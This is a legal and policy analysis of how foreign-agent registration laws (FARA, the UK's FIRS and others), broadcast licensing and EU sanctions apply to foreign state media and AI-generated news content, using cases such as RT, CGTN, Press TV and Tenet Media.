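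Registration made these outlets publish contracts, staff names and accounts of their spending, and put a notice on their material. It did not require them to change their programmes. Other people's reactions had larger effects. The committee of journalists that controls broadcasters' access to Congress withdrew RT's credentials within weeks of its registration, and declined to renew CGTN's in 2019. RT America stayed on the air for more than four years as a registered agent, then closed in March 2022 after television distributors dropped it over the invasion of Ukraine. CGTN America still operates.

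### Enforcement since February 2025

In memos issued on 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal cases under FARA, and under a related statute on agents of foreign governments, to conduct similar to "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, the FBI unit that had investigated covert influence operations since 2017. The FARA Unit kept its civil powers and was to concentrate on regulation and guidance. The loss of the task force probably matters more for anonymous news sites than the limit on prosecutions, because investigators must find an agent before the department can decide whether to charge one.

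Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecution in 2025. The government dropped foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, citing the memo, and the president later pardoned him on the remaining charges. Other older cases continued. Prosecutors accuse Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, of acting for China. Her trial ended in a hung jury in December 2025, and jury selection for a retrial is due in January 2027. FARA.us reports that in May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of conspiring to violate FARA and failing to register. None of these cases concerned a news outlet.

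The courts have also limited the duty to register. In *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the duty ends when the agent stops acting for the principal. The government can still prosecute for up to five years after the agent's last act, but it can no longer obtain a civil order to register. The ruling may be much more useful to operators of disposable websites than to well-known career lobbyists, because operators who close a site before the FARA Unit finishes its inquiries never have to disclose that they ran it. The Foreign Agents Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill that went to committee in 2025, would let the attorney general order registration even after the agent has stopped acting for the principal.

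The department has meanwhile been revising its regulations, which it last amended in 2007. The January 2025 proposal would make several changes that bear directly on translated and synthetic material:

- The notice would have to be in the same language as the material and name the country where the foreign principal is located.
- Broadcasts would carry it at the beginning and the end, and every hour if they run longer than that. Internet video aimed at an American audience would count as a broadcast.
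- Where material carries a byline, or identifies a digital author or account, the notice would appear there too.
- If a platform leaves too little room for the words, the post would have to include them as an image.

The proposal does not treat AI-generated material separately, so an artificial newsreader on a registered channel would need the same notice as a human one. The notice would identify who was behind the newscast, but a separate AI label would be needed to disclose that the newsreader was not a real person.

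The proposal's future was unclear for eighteen months. In August 2026, days after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" the proposals. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the rule should clarify the labelling of digital media and widen exemptions that companies and law firms use. The department gave no date, and FARA.us, which follows the rulemaking, had reported no final rule by late November.

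On 16 September the department issued a press release warning unregistered agents of civil and criminal penalties. It mentioned "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding", according to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That description fits secretly paid commentators well, and traditional spies less well. Wiley reads the release as a possible sign of more enforcement, but by late 2026 the release had not led to any known case against a covert media operation.

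While the federal government hesitated, six states, by Saul Ewing's count, passed laws modelled on FARA in 2025. The Texas and Louisiana laws cover lobbyists. Nebraska and Oklahoma require anyone who acts as an agent for a principal in certain hostile countries to register, and this could include a publisher. A wilful breach in Oklahoma can bring five years in prison.

### The British scheme and its two tiers

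The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. One tier covers political influence on behalf of almost any foreign government. The other, "enhanced" tier covers activity of any kind for states that ministers have specified, so far Russia and Iran.

| | US: FARA | UK: political influence tier | UK: enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|---|
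| On whose behalf | Any foreign government, party, company or person | Foreign governments and ruling parties | Specified Russian and Iranian state bodies |
| Required connection | Order, request, direction or control | Direction | Direction |
| Activities | Politics, publicity, information services, handling money, lobbying | Lobbying, undisclosed public communication, or payments, if meant to influence UK politics | All |
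| Time to register | 10 days | 28 days | 10 days, and before the activity starts |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years |

"Direction" is narrower than the American "request". A request from a foreign government can count as direction only if it carries some element of control or expectation, such as a contract or the prospect of reward. General funding is not direction.

The political tier also differs from FARA by counting a public communication as influence only when it is not reasonably clear that a foreign power made or directed it. A programme that carries the name of a foreign government's own broadcaster is therefore outside this part of the scheme in most cases, but the same programme without the name is covered. FARA requires broadcasters to register whether or not they are open about their link to a foreign government.

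The British scheme exempts recognised news publishers, and whether a foreign state broadcaster can use the exemption depends on how it operates. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same term to cover the BBC, the Welsh channel S4C and any broadcaster with a British licence that publishes news. Other publishers qualify if news is their main business, different people produce it under editorial control, and they follow a standards code, handle complaints and publish their name, address and owner. State ownership does not disqualify them. If the term has the same meaning in the registration scheme, a state broadcaster that discloses its ownership and meets the other conditions could claim the exemption. RT could not, because the Act's definition excludes entities under UK sanctions, and Britain sanctioned RT's operator, TV-Novosti, in March 2022.

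The exemption adds little for open broadcasters, since the political tier already leaves out communications whose source is clear. A covert site would gain far more from it, but it would have to publish the name of whoever controls it, so it could not stay covert.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme has been in force since December 2018. It requires registration from people who lobby, communicate with the public or spend money to influence Australian politics for a foreign government, a foreign political party, or a company or individual that a foreign government controls. The scheme is narrower than FARA because it covers only foreign principals with state or party connections. It has produced few registrations from the countries whose influence prompted it, and in 2024 a parliamentary committee found serious flaws and recommended substantial reform.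 Canada passed its Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024. The Act creates an independent commissioner and gives people 14 days to register an arrangement. Its definition of influence expressly includes spreading political information through social media. The registry had not opened by the start of 2026, when the government was still consulting on the regulations.

### The translated talk show

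The easiest of the earlier test cases is the machine-dubbed talk show that a state broadcaster publishes under its own logo. If an American company produces or distributes the show for the broadcaster, that company is an agent and must label it. The proposed rule would require the label to be in the language of each dubbed version, Spanish or Vietnamese, and the company could translate it along with the script at no extra cost.

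AI-generated state media may involve no American company. RT America needed a studio in Washington and American presenters, and T&R Productions registered because it employed them there. A broadcaster that can generate an American-sounding host in Moscow has less reason to set up in the United States, and without a person there, FARA applies to hardly anyone. A video platform that hosts the channel on its standard terms differs from RM Broadcasting, which had contracted specifically to air one principal's programmes, and the Justice Department has not treated platforms as agents. Viewers still see the channel's logo, though, so the main purpose of disclosure is partly served without a registration.

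The talk show probably requires no registration under the political tier of the British scheme, because its source is clear. Under the enhanced tier, a person in the UK who arranges its distribution at the direction of the Russian or Iranian state would have to register, whether or not the show carries a logo.

### The local paper that is neither local nor a paper

Disclosure laws exist to expose unbranded sites that publish rewritten copy from state news agencies, but these are also the sites to which the laws are hardest to apply. The news agency is clearly a foreign principal, and the site's operator clearly publishes. Enforcers must still prove that the operator acted at the agency's request and that some of the work took place in the United States.

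A site may rewrite RT's articles because RT ordered it, because its owner admires Putin, or because the copy is free, so textual similarity does not prove a request. Contracts, payments and messages show whether there was one, but AI-generated text contains no trace of them. The operators of the French sites accidentally published prompts that show the slant they wanted but not who had asked for it. The domain registration that exposed the Falsos Amigos network was much better evidence than any of its articles.

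Location raises a harder problem. The BBC linked DC Weekly, the fake American news site, to a former Florida deputy sheriff who had moved to Moscow. His citizenship would make him easier to prosecute if he came home, but FARA would apply only if he acted within the United States, directly or through someone else. Paying a freelancer in Ohio to post the stories would meet that condition, but renting a server there on standard terms probably would not. American authorities have therefore often preferred to seize the domain, which they can do without a registered agent.

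The British political tier covers public communications that conceal a foreign power's role, which describes this site almost exactly and fits it better than the American wording does. Someone in Manchester who ran the site at a foreign government's direction, to influence an election or a government decision, would commit an offence by not registering. But the activity has to take place in the UK, so operators who stay abroad have the same defence as they do in America.

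### The commentator and the invented investor

Registration laws fit the paid commentator best, because this person is famous, lives in the country and has a bank account there. The closest real example is Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that produced political videos for social media. A September 2024 indictment concerning the company charges two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. Both remain at large, according to FARA.us' *Two Employees of Russian State-Controlled Media Outlet Indicted*.

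According to the indictment, RT sent Tenet almost $10 million through foreign shell companies, which was most of Tenet's revenue. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. It recruited well-known American commentators, one on a contract worth $400,000 a month for four videos a week. When they asked where the money came from, they received a profile of Eduard Grigoriann, a fictitious wealthy European banker. Prosecutors alleged that Tenet's two founders knew their backers were Russian, but did not charge the founders or the commentators in that indictment.

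The statute explains the choice of defendants fairly well. Tenet was an American company, but it could not use the news exclusion once a foreign principal was paying for its work. RT's employees were in Moscow and acted within the United States through Tenet. The commentators worked at the request of a company that RT financed in major part, which is the indirect way of becoming an agent, and the definition does not require the agent to know who is at the end of the chain. Criminal liability, however, requires wilfulness. A commentator who believes in the invented banker cannot wilfully conceal a Russian broadcaster, so the deception also protected the commentators from criminal liability.

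The commentator in the test case knows who is paying, so he cannot plead ignorance. He could still argue that nobody told him what to say and that he held the same opinions before the money arrived. This argument has some force, because FARA requires an order, a request, direction or control, and a gift without conditions is none of these. But a contract for weekly videos is a request, and few broadcasters pay hundreds of thousands of dollars without such a contract. It is doubtful that prosecutors would bring such a case under the Bondi memo, because secretly sponsored punditry does not much resemble espionage.

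In Britain, the duty to register depends largely on which country is behind the money. If China's state broadcaster directs the commentator, he must register only if he aims to influence British politics, such as an election or a minister's decision, and praising China's economy is unlikely to meet that test. If the Russian state directs him, he must register work of any kind, and the maximum sentence rises to five years. His lawyers would probably argue that RT is a separate organisation and not one of the state bodies specified in the regulations, so prosecutors would have to show that the state directed him through RT. An individual pundit could not easily claim to be a recognised news publisher, because the definition refers to material produced by several people. British law is also less lenient toward people who don't ask who is behind an arrangement, since prosecutors can rely on what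 a person ought reasonably to have known. A commentator paid by a banker who cannot be found online might therefore be unable to plead ignorance.

Registration rules for creators vary across the rest of Europe. The EU has no common register where creators must declare payments from RT like those the State Department alleged in 2024. The European Commission proposed one in December 2023, and the Parliament and the member states were still working on it two years later. France passed its own registration law in July 2024. In a country without such a law, a creator whom RT pays to make videos does not have to register the payment, though sanctions on RT may make taking the money unlawful.

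### Whether software can be an agent

AI companies call software that carries out tasks on its own an "agent", but under FARA only a person can be an agent of a foreign principal. The act defines a "person" as an individual, a partnership, a corporation or another combination of individuals. A program that picks stories from TASS, Russia's state news agency, rewrites them and posts them is therefore a tool of whoever set it running. Britain's scheme also applies to persons. Where states require bots to disclose that they are bots, the duty falls on the people who deploy them.

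A broadcaster cannot escape registration by delegating to a machine, any more than it could by using a printing press, and in most cases this is the right result. One difficulty is that an operator might tell a program only to "cover world news and maximise traffic", and the program might come to rely on Russian state copy because it is free and plentiful. The site would then publish a good deal of state media, but because no state had requested this, there would be no agent to register under FARA. FARA would also leave out a human editor who made the same choice, but a program can more easily publish in 20 languages.

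The other difficulty is how much a registration reveals. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every employee except clerical staff who acts to further the foreign principal's interests must file a short statement. A bureau with 40 writers, translators and presenters therefore puts 40 names on a public register. If software does their work, the same output may produce a filing with three names. The filing would be accurate, but a reader could learn much less from it about how the operation worked.

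When an AI model writes an article at a state broadcaster's request, the user is the only plausible registrant. The AI company doesn't publish the article or act in the broadcaster's interests in any ordinary sense, and selling the same service to everyone looks like the private trade that FARA exempts. The company might still count as an agent on a very literal reading of "request".

### The objection from free speech

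Congress did not intend registration to be neutral. FARA's supporters hoped that the "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propaganda, according to FARA.us' *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. A rule designed to deter lawful speech by exposing the speaker raises a constitutional problem, which the Supreme Court has considered twice from different sides.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law borrowed its definition of propaganda from FARA. Corliss Lamont, who published political pamphlets, sued after the Post Office detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court reasoned that making people tell the government they wanted such mail would discourage them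 from receiving it, especially those with sensitive jobs, and so limited their First Amendment rights. The decision protects Americans' right to read what foreign governments write from abroad, although those governments have no First Amendment rights of their own.

In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain that the Justice Department had classified as "political propaganda" under FARA. He produced survey evidence that showing films with that designation would damage his chances of re-election. The Court accepted this as enough of an injury to let him sue, but ruled against him by five votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the statute did not ban, edit or detain the films. It defined "political propaganda" broadly enough to include accurate material, and the label on the films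 did not have to use those words. Keene was also free to add any explanation he liked.

The dissenters thought it unrealistic to treat "propaganda" as a neutral term, and Congress eventually took a similar view, replacing the phrase with "informational materials" in 1995. The ruling on disclosure still stands. In 2021, Australia's High Court similarly upheld, by five to two, the duty to register political communications made for a foreign principal.

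The majority's reasoning is fairly convincing when the label only informs, as on a CGTN press release. It is weaker when the label leads others to punish the outlet, as happened with the loss of press credentials, and weakest when officials choose whom to pursue. In 1951 the government prosecuted W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and activist, under FARA, along with fellow officers of the Peace Information Center who had campaigned against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum directed counter-terrorism investigators to look into suspected FARA violations by non-governmental organisations that support political violence. These investigators have a lot of discretion because a mere "request" can create an agent under the statute.

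Russia has repeatedly broadened its "foreign agent" law, which it first applied to charities in 2012. In November 2017 Putin signed a law extending it to media with foreign funding, in retaliation for RT's registration in the United States. Within weeks the justice ministry had listed Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Later amendments reached individual journalists, and since December 2022 being "under foreign influence" has been enough for listing, even without foreign money. In April 2021 the ministry listed Meduza, a Russian-language news site based in Latvia. Meduza had to place a long notice in large type above every article and advertisement, and it lost most of its advertisers within weeks. Since 2024 a separate law has banned advertising with listed outlets.

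The Russian government justified these measures by pointing to FARA. The two laws use similar terms but differ in who decides and in the consequences. A Russian official adds an outlet to the list, and the outlet must then challenge the decision in a Russian court. American officials have to persuade a judge, which is why AJ+ could ignore their letter. A registered outlet in the United States can sell advertising, and its readers face no penalty. Defenders of FARA can fairly cite these differences, but the differences come mostly from the courts and prosecutors' restraint, not from the definition of an agent. In 2025 Georgia's government adopted what it described as a word-for-word translation of FARA, during a campaign against the country's independent media.

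## Licensing: who controls a channel

A broadcaster must apply for a licence before it starts a channel and must satisfy the regulator about who runs it, whereas registration leaves the authorities to find the agent. AJ+ could ignore a letter about registration, but an applicant that leaves questions unanswered does not get a licence. States can require this because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression, expressly allows them to license broadcasting. European democracies do not license newspapers or websites, so these requirements rarely apply to anyone who publishes only online.

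### What a British licence demands

A British licence must be held by the channel's provider. Ofcom's *Guidance on the licensing position of the 'provider of a service'* gives the legal definition of a provider as the person with "general control" over which programmes make up the service, whether or not that person controls each programme's content or the distribution. In practice, this is whoever chooses the programmes and arranges the schedule, according to Ofcom's guide for applicants, *Television Licensable Content Service (TLCS)* (2020). A company that only passes on a finished channel does not qualify. According to Woods's *Ofcom Revocation of Star China Media Limited Broadcasting Licence* (2021), a licence holder can neither sublet the licence nor be another body's puppet.

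Using software to do the work does not change who the provider is, just as it does not exempt anyone from registration. Even if a language model writes every script and compiles the schedule, whoever sets the model's instructions and can change them still has general control.

A licence holder must meet other requirements besides control. The Broadcasting Act 1990 disqualifies bodies whose aims are wholly or mainly political, and any body they control, but state funding alone does not disqualify a broadcaster. Ofcom must also remain satisfied that the holder is a "fit and proper person". The channel must follow Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which requires accurate news and "due impartiality", with the strictest standard for news about major political controversies. A channel may present the Russian government's case on Ukraine, but it must also give proper weight to other views.

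### Three revocations

Press TV, Iran's English-language channel, lost its UK licence because Ofcom concluded that the licence holder lacked general control of the channel. In 2011 Ofcom was considering a penalty because the channel had shown an interview with Maziar Bahari, a journalist for Newsweek and Channel 4, which its interviewers had obtained under duress while he was in an Iranian prison. During the hearing, the licence holder, a London company called Press TV Limited, made statements suggesting that an affiliate in Tehran ran the channel. Ofcom fined the company £100,000 for the interview and offered to help it license the Tehran operation, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom revokes Press TV licence* (2012). The company never applied, and Ofcom revoked the licence. Digital TV Europe's *Press TV loses UK licence* (2012) reproduces Ofcom's statement, which cites the lack of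 general control and not the interview. If the Tehran company had applied, the channel might have stayed on air in Britain.

CGTN's case began in early 2020 with a complaint that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled the licence holder, Star China Media Limited. Ofcom (2021) found that the company only distributed the channel. None of the channel's decision-makers appeared to work for Star China Media, and a Global Editorial Board in a different company, CGTN Corporation, had the final say over programmes. CGTN accepted this and asked to transfer the licence to CGTN Corporation.

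Ofcom refused to transfer the licence to CGTN Corporation because the application lacked crucial information and because Ofcom considered the company disqualified. CGTN Corporation belonged to CCTV, and through it to the party-controlled China Media Group. CGTN had promised to separate itself from CCTV but did not do so. The party's control therefore blocked the transfer, and Ofcom revoked the licence because the existing holder did not control the channel. Ofcom dealt separately with the channel's biased coverage of the Hong Kong protests.

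RT was harder to remove because the company that ran it, TV-Novosti, had held its licence since 2012. Ofcom recorded 15 breaches of the Code against TV-Novosti up to 2017 and seven more in 2018, all for partiality on subjects such as the Salisbury poisonings and Syria. It fined TV-Novosti £200,000 for the 2018 breaches, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decisions in 2021, but RT kept its licence. In 2018 Ofcom also declined to treat a government's conduct as decisive when judging the broadcasters that government funds, because many of them would then fail regardless of their programmes.

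The invasion of Ukraine changed this assessment. Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, dated 18 March 2022, argues that a newsroom based in Russia and dependent on state money could not report the war accurately, because Russia had just made "false" information about its armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The Code requires accurate and impartial news, so TV-Novosti could not be a responsible broadcaster.

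RT had grounds for complaint. Ofcom had recorded no breach by the channel for almost four years and had not yet decided any of its 29 open investigations into RT's war coverage. It gave notice on 8 March and revoked the licences ten days later. RT said that it could not find lawyers in Britain and declined to attend a hearing. The channel had already been off British television since 2 March, because new EU sanctions stopped its suppliers from serving it, though Ofcom replied that RT could have returned through another platform at any time. Ofcom later found a breach in all 29 cases, which supports its prediction about RT's coverage, although the same regulator made both judgments. Ofcom's reasoning about Russian law is persuasive, but it would exclude almost any news channel made in Russia, however good its past record.

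| Channel and date | Licence holder | Reason for revocation | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press TV, January 2012 | Press TV Limited, London | Tehran chose the programmes | Communications Act 2003, sections 362(2) and 238(4) |
| CGTN, February 2021 | Star China Media Limited | Holder only distributed the channel | Communications Act 2003, section 238(4) |
| RT, March 2022 | TV-Novosti, Moscow | Holder no longer fit and proper | Broadcasting Acts 1990 and 1996, section 3(3) |

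### One licence for the whole of Europe

Under the country-of-origin rule in the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, one member state supervises each broadcaster, and the others must let its channels in without requiring their own licences. They can suspend a channel only on narrow grounds, such as incitement to hatred or a serious threat to public security, and the European Commission checks whether the suspension was justified. Lithuania used this exception in 2015 to suspend RTR Planeta, a Russian state channel under Swedish jurisdiction.

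Jurisdiction over a broadcaster normally goes to the country where it has its head office and makes its editorial decisions, so broadcasters cannot simply choose their supervisor. If the head office is in the EU but the decisions are made outside it, the country of the head office still has jurisdiction if a significant part of the workforce is there. Only a broadcaster with no such base in the EU comes under the country from which it sends its signal up to a satellite or, failing that, the country whose satellite capacity it uses. The European Convention on Transfrontier Television, a Council of Europe treaty, has similar rules for the 21 countries that have ratified it, including Serbia and the UK.

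RT first applied for a German-language television licence in Luxembourg, which would have let it broadcast across the EU. Luxembourg refused in August 2021 because RT's German operation was based in Berlin and so came under German jurisdiction. RT then obtained a Serbian licence. It launched RT DE on 16 December (Ukrow, 2022, *Proceedings opened against RT for broadcasting without a licence*). RT argued that the channel was produced in Moscow and that the European Convention on Transfrontier Television entitled it to broadcast into Germany.

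The Berlin regulator opened proceedings the next day. Within a week the satellite operator Eutelsat had dropped the channel, after the European group of media regulators contacted it, according to European Western Balkans' *Serbian REM* (2021). On 1 February 2022 the joint licensing commission of Germany's regional media regulators banned RT DE. According to its press release, Die Medienanstalten's *Senden ohne Rundfunklizenz* (2022), a Berlin company, RT DE Productions GmbH, was running the channel under its own editorial responsibility without a German licence or any other permission valid under European law. The ban covered the satellite signal, the online live stream and the RT News app.

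The Berlin Administrative Court provisionally upheld the ban on 17 March (Etteldorf, 2022, *VG Berlin confirms mabb's RT DE broadcast ban in interim proceedings*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Berlin regulator had found RT DE still available on several websites on 5 March, demanded a €25,000 penalty and threatened another of €40,000. By then the EU had banned RT altogether, so the licence hardly mattered.

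CGTN used the same rules to return to German cable. Its British licence had also covered Germany, so Ofcom's decision to revoke it took the channel off Vodafone's German cable network. CGTN had applied to the French regulator, then called the CSA, in December 2020, before it lost the British licence. French law lets a non-European channel broadcast if it uses a French satellite and sends its signal up from France, and the CSA found that CGTN met both conditions, according to Taiwan News. The CSA did not need to approve the channel's ownership or programmes beforehand. DW reports that Vodafone restored CGTN on 5 March 2021, about a month after the revocation. AIB's *France licences Chinese international channel CGTN* reports that the CSA promised to monitor the channel closely and listed its duties under French law, including impartiality and a ban on inciting hatred. The list did not include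 a British-style disqualification for party control.

The Convention also gave CGTN a way to return to Britain. According to CGTN, Ofcom acknowledged that the channel could return under French jurisdiction. In August 2021 CGTN reappeared on Freeview, Britain's free digital television service, but by a different route, described in RXTV Info's *CGTN announces return to the UK* (2021). Selecting channel 264 opened an internet portal called Vision TV, which streamed CGTN alongside other channels. Because the portal was unregulated, its channels did not need an Ofcom licence, and viewers saw only a warning about its content.

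CGTN succeeded where RT DE failed because it had no base in any EU country comparable to RT DE's company in Berlin, so it could rely on the location of its satellite uplink. Generative AI may make CGTN's position easier to copy. If software in Beijing writes and voices a channel's German bulletins, the channel may have no significant workforce in any EU country, in which case its choice of satellite uplink decides which regulator supervises it. The EU ban closes this route to RT, but broadcasters that the EU has not sanctioned can still use it.

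### Adapting the licence

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU regulation, addresses the problem that one country's lenient decision can bind the rest. Article 17, in force since May 2025, covers media services from outside the EU that reach audiences inside it by any means. If regulators in at least two member states ask, the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, coordinates their response to a service that seriously threatens public security. The Board can consider whether a foreign government controls the service, and it can issue opinions that national regulators must do their utmost to follow.

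Article 17 is not limited to television, so it could in principle cover a state broadcaster's website. But it creates no EU licence and no power to ban anything, so a regulator that cannot block a website under national law still cannot do so after the Board recommends it. The security threshold also excludes most of what CGTN broadcasts, such as flattering reports on Chinese development.

France has shifted the duty to comply from broadcasters to the companies that carry them. Its regulator, Arcom, can order satellite operators to stop carrying channels under EU sanctions, and a law of 21 May 2024 strengthened its powers over online services. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reports that the satellite operator Eutelsat had to drop several Russian channels after 2022 and two more, STS and Channel 5, in 2025, which cost it about €16 million a year. The watchdog also reports that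 Arcom ordered the blocking of 19 websites of sanctioned media in July 2025, and asked internet providers and search engines to block 35 in February 2026.

By early March 2026 there was no public record of a French fine for carrying a sanctioned channel. Eutelsat transmits more than 6,500 channels, too many for Arcom to watch. André Lange of the Denis Diderot Committee, a group that campaigns for the sanctions, told Detector Media that the regulator relies largely on reports from organisations like his. Arcom's power to act against sanctioned channels also depends on the EU's sanctions list, so it gives the regulator no extra authority over CGTN.

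In the United States, foreign governments cannot hold a broadcasting licence, but they can buy time on stations that have one. Sputnik reached Washington listeners this way through RM Broadcasting, the Florida company that had to register as an agent. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, began requiring stations to announce on air when a foreign government, its party or its registered agent has paid for or supplied a programme aired in bought time, and to name the country. Stations have to ask whoever buys the airtime. The FCC also wanted them to check the answers against the FARA register and its own list of foreign media outlets, but a federal appeals court struck down this requirement in 2022. The version the FCC adopted in 2024 relies on written certifications, or on buyers showing that they have searched the official lists themselves.

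The announcement improves on FARA by reaching listeners who would never look at a register. But it partly depends on FARA, because an agent who has failed to register does not appear in the official records and may lie to the station. It also does not cover video that a foreign broadcaster posts directly online.

### Services that need no licence

In Britain, a channel normally needs a licence only if it appears on a regulated programme guide, such as Freeview's or Sky's on-screen listings, according to the UK government's *Government statement on the future regulation of television electronic programme guides*, published in February 2026. The list of regulated guides had not changed since the UK left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, so newer internet guides and their channels were outside the system.

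Regulations that came into force on 16 June 2026 cover newer guides from existing providers, such as Sky Glass, and portals that viewers open through a regulated guide, as Vision TV's viewers did. According to the law firm CMS, existing providers needed licences for their newer guides by 1 December 2026. Portals have until June 2027, and the channels on both have until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert reports that the government expected the regulations to add about 10 guides and 70 channels to the licensing system.

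The change need not remove CGTN. Channels under the jurisdiction of another Convention country are exempt even when they appear on a regulated guide, so a channel under French supervision would not need a British licence. The regulations also do not cover guides that exist only on phones and laptops, because the government thought covering them would expand Ofcom's role disproportionately. A government paper of June 2026 raised the possibility of regulating television-like services by where audiences watch them instead of how they are delivered, but made no firm proposal.

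According to Ofcom, an on-demand video service normally comes under British rules only if its head office is in the UK and its editorial decisions are made there. The Media Act 2024 adds stricter duties for services with more than 500,000 UK users, including foreign ones. About 20 services exceed that threshold. Lewis Silkin's *The latest updates on Ofcom's Media Act implementation plans* (2026) says that the new code for these services will require accurate and impartial news, with fines of up to £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue. Ofcom consulted on the code during 2026.

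| How a foreign state broadcaster reaches British viewers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Channel on a regulated guide | Ofcom licence, unless another Convention country has jurisdiction |
| Channel on a portal opened through a regulated guide | Licence by December 2027, with the same exception |
| Channel on any other internet guide | No licence |
| On-demand service with over 500,000 UK users | No licence, but stricter content rules once the code applies |
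| Smaller on-demand service run from abroad | No licence and generally no British content rules |
| Videos on its own website or a video platform | No licence |

The videos in the last row can still be regulated, since Ofcom has separate online-safety powers over platforms. German law is stricter about live streams. It treats a scheduled stream as broadcasting even without a transmitter, a rule that affected RT DE. It exempts small streams, including those with an average of fewer than 20,000 simultaneous viewers.

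### The talk show and the local paper

The machine-dubbed talk show needs no licence in Britain as long as the state broadcaster publishes it only online. The on-demand code could apply if the broadcaster's app attracted more than 500,000 British users, but few foreign state broadcasters have that many. Germany would treat a continuous German-language stream as broadcasting if enough people watched it, but individual episodes on demand need no licence.

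If the broadcaster also wants cable and satellite viewers, licensing applies in full. Each British licence covers a single service, so ten dubbed channels would probably need ten licences. At Ofcom's 2020 rates, that would cost £25,000 in application fees and at least £10,000 a year, which a large state broadcaster can easily afford. The main obstacle is compliance, because the licence holder is responsible for accuracy and impartiality in every language and could hardly excuse a biased Urdu version by blaming the translation software. The broadcaster would therefore find it difficult to do without human editors, who account for most of the cost of machine translation.

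The unbranded local news site needs no licence anywhere in Europe, because it publishes text. Britain would still not require a licence if the site added video bulletins read by a synthetic presenter. A regular live bulletin in German might need one, but only if it had a sizeable audience. Germany also requires journalistic websites to name a responsible person and follow journalistic standards, and its regulators can take action against sites that don't comply. However, an operator abroad that uses fictitious reporters can also name a fictitious editor as the responsible person.

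Ofcom asked CGTN who chose its stories, who employed its staff, and which organisation was behind it. A reader of such a site would want answers to the same questions. Ofcom could insist on answers because CGTN wanted a licence, which only a regulator could grant. The site's operators need a domain name and hosting, which they can buy in minutes from a company that asks for little more than payment.

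## The EU broadcasting ban and US sanctions: whose content, and who may not carry it

Since March 2022, EU law has banned people and companies from distributing the output of certain Russian outlets. The ban applies to whoever carries the material, so authorities can act against a cable company or a German blogger without reaching anyone in Moscow. They must still decide what counts as an outlet's material, which is harder when software has rewritten the text.

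### Article 2f, phrase by phrase

The ban is Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on economic sanctions against Russia. It forbids "operators" to broadcast any content "by" the outlets named in Annex XV, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it. It covers distribution "by any means", with examples ranging from cable and satellite to pre-installed apps.

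The European Commission's *Media* (2026), a set of answers that guides companies on the ban, interprets "broadcast" as distributing any type of content to an audience by any route, including short extracts and news items. This is broader than most readers would expect, because in the EU's media law the word suggests television and similar programmes, which would leave out text on a website. Baade (2023), in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, accepts the broad reading but criticises the drafting, since nobody speaks of "broadcasting" a website. The French text uses *diffuser*, which does fit a website, and Baade suspects that the drafters worked in French and the translators lost the meaning. The annex also supports the broad reading, because the Council of the EU, where national governments decide on sanctions, listed Sputnik there from the start, and Sputnik runs websites and a radio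 service but no television channel.

The ban extends well beyond publishers because it also covers those who "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to a broadcast. In the Commission's view, it applies to search engines, social networks, hosting companies, services that store temporary copies of web pages, and anyone who helps pass a listed outlet's material to other media. The Commission adds that these companies cannot rely on the EU rule that protects online services from a general duty to monitor their users.

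The regulation never defined "operators", and it took a criminal case to settle the meaning. "Content by" still has no definition.

### Thirty-two outlets, until July 2027

The Council has added to Annex XV six times since the first list:

| Adopted | Outlets added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | RT's English, UK, German, French and Spanish services; Sputnik | 6 |
| June 2022 | RTR Planeta, Russia 24, TV Centre International | 9 |
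| December 2022 | NTV/NTV Mir, Rossiya 1, REN TV, Pervyi Kanal | 13 |
| February 2023 | RT and Sputnik in Arabic | 15 |
| June 2023 | RT Balkan, Oriental Review, Tsargrad, New Eastern Outlook, Katehon | 20 |
| May 2024 | Voice of Europe, RIA Novosti, Izvestia, Rossiyskaya Gazeta | 24 |
| February 2025 | Eight outlets, among them Lenta, EADaily, NewsFront and Krasnaya Zvezda | 32 |

Baade lists the additions up to February 2023. The legal database Better Regulation reproduces the names added in June 2023 (Better Regulation, 2023) and May 2024 (Better Regulation, 2024). The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine* that the ban on the last eight took effect on 9 April 2025. The British defence think tank RUSI also counted 32 outlets in 2025, in its commentary *Defending Democracy*. The number appears to have held since then,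 as the recitals of the July 2026 sanctions package, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), mention no new outlets. The Council announced in *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) that the economic sanctions, including the ban, would continue until 31 July 2027.

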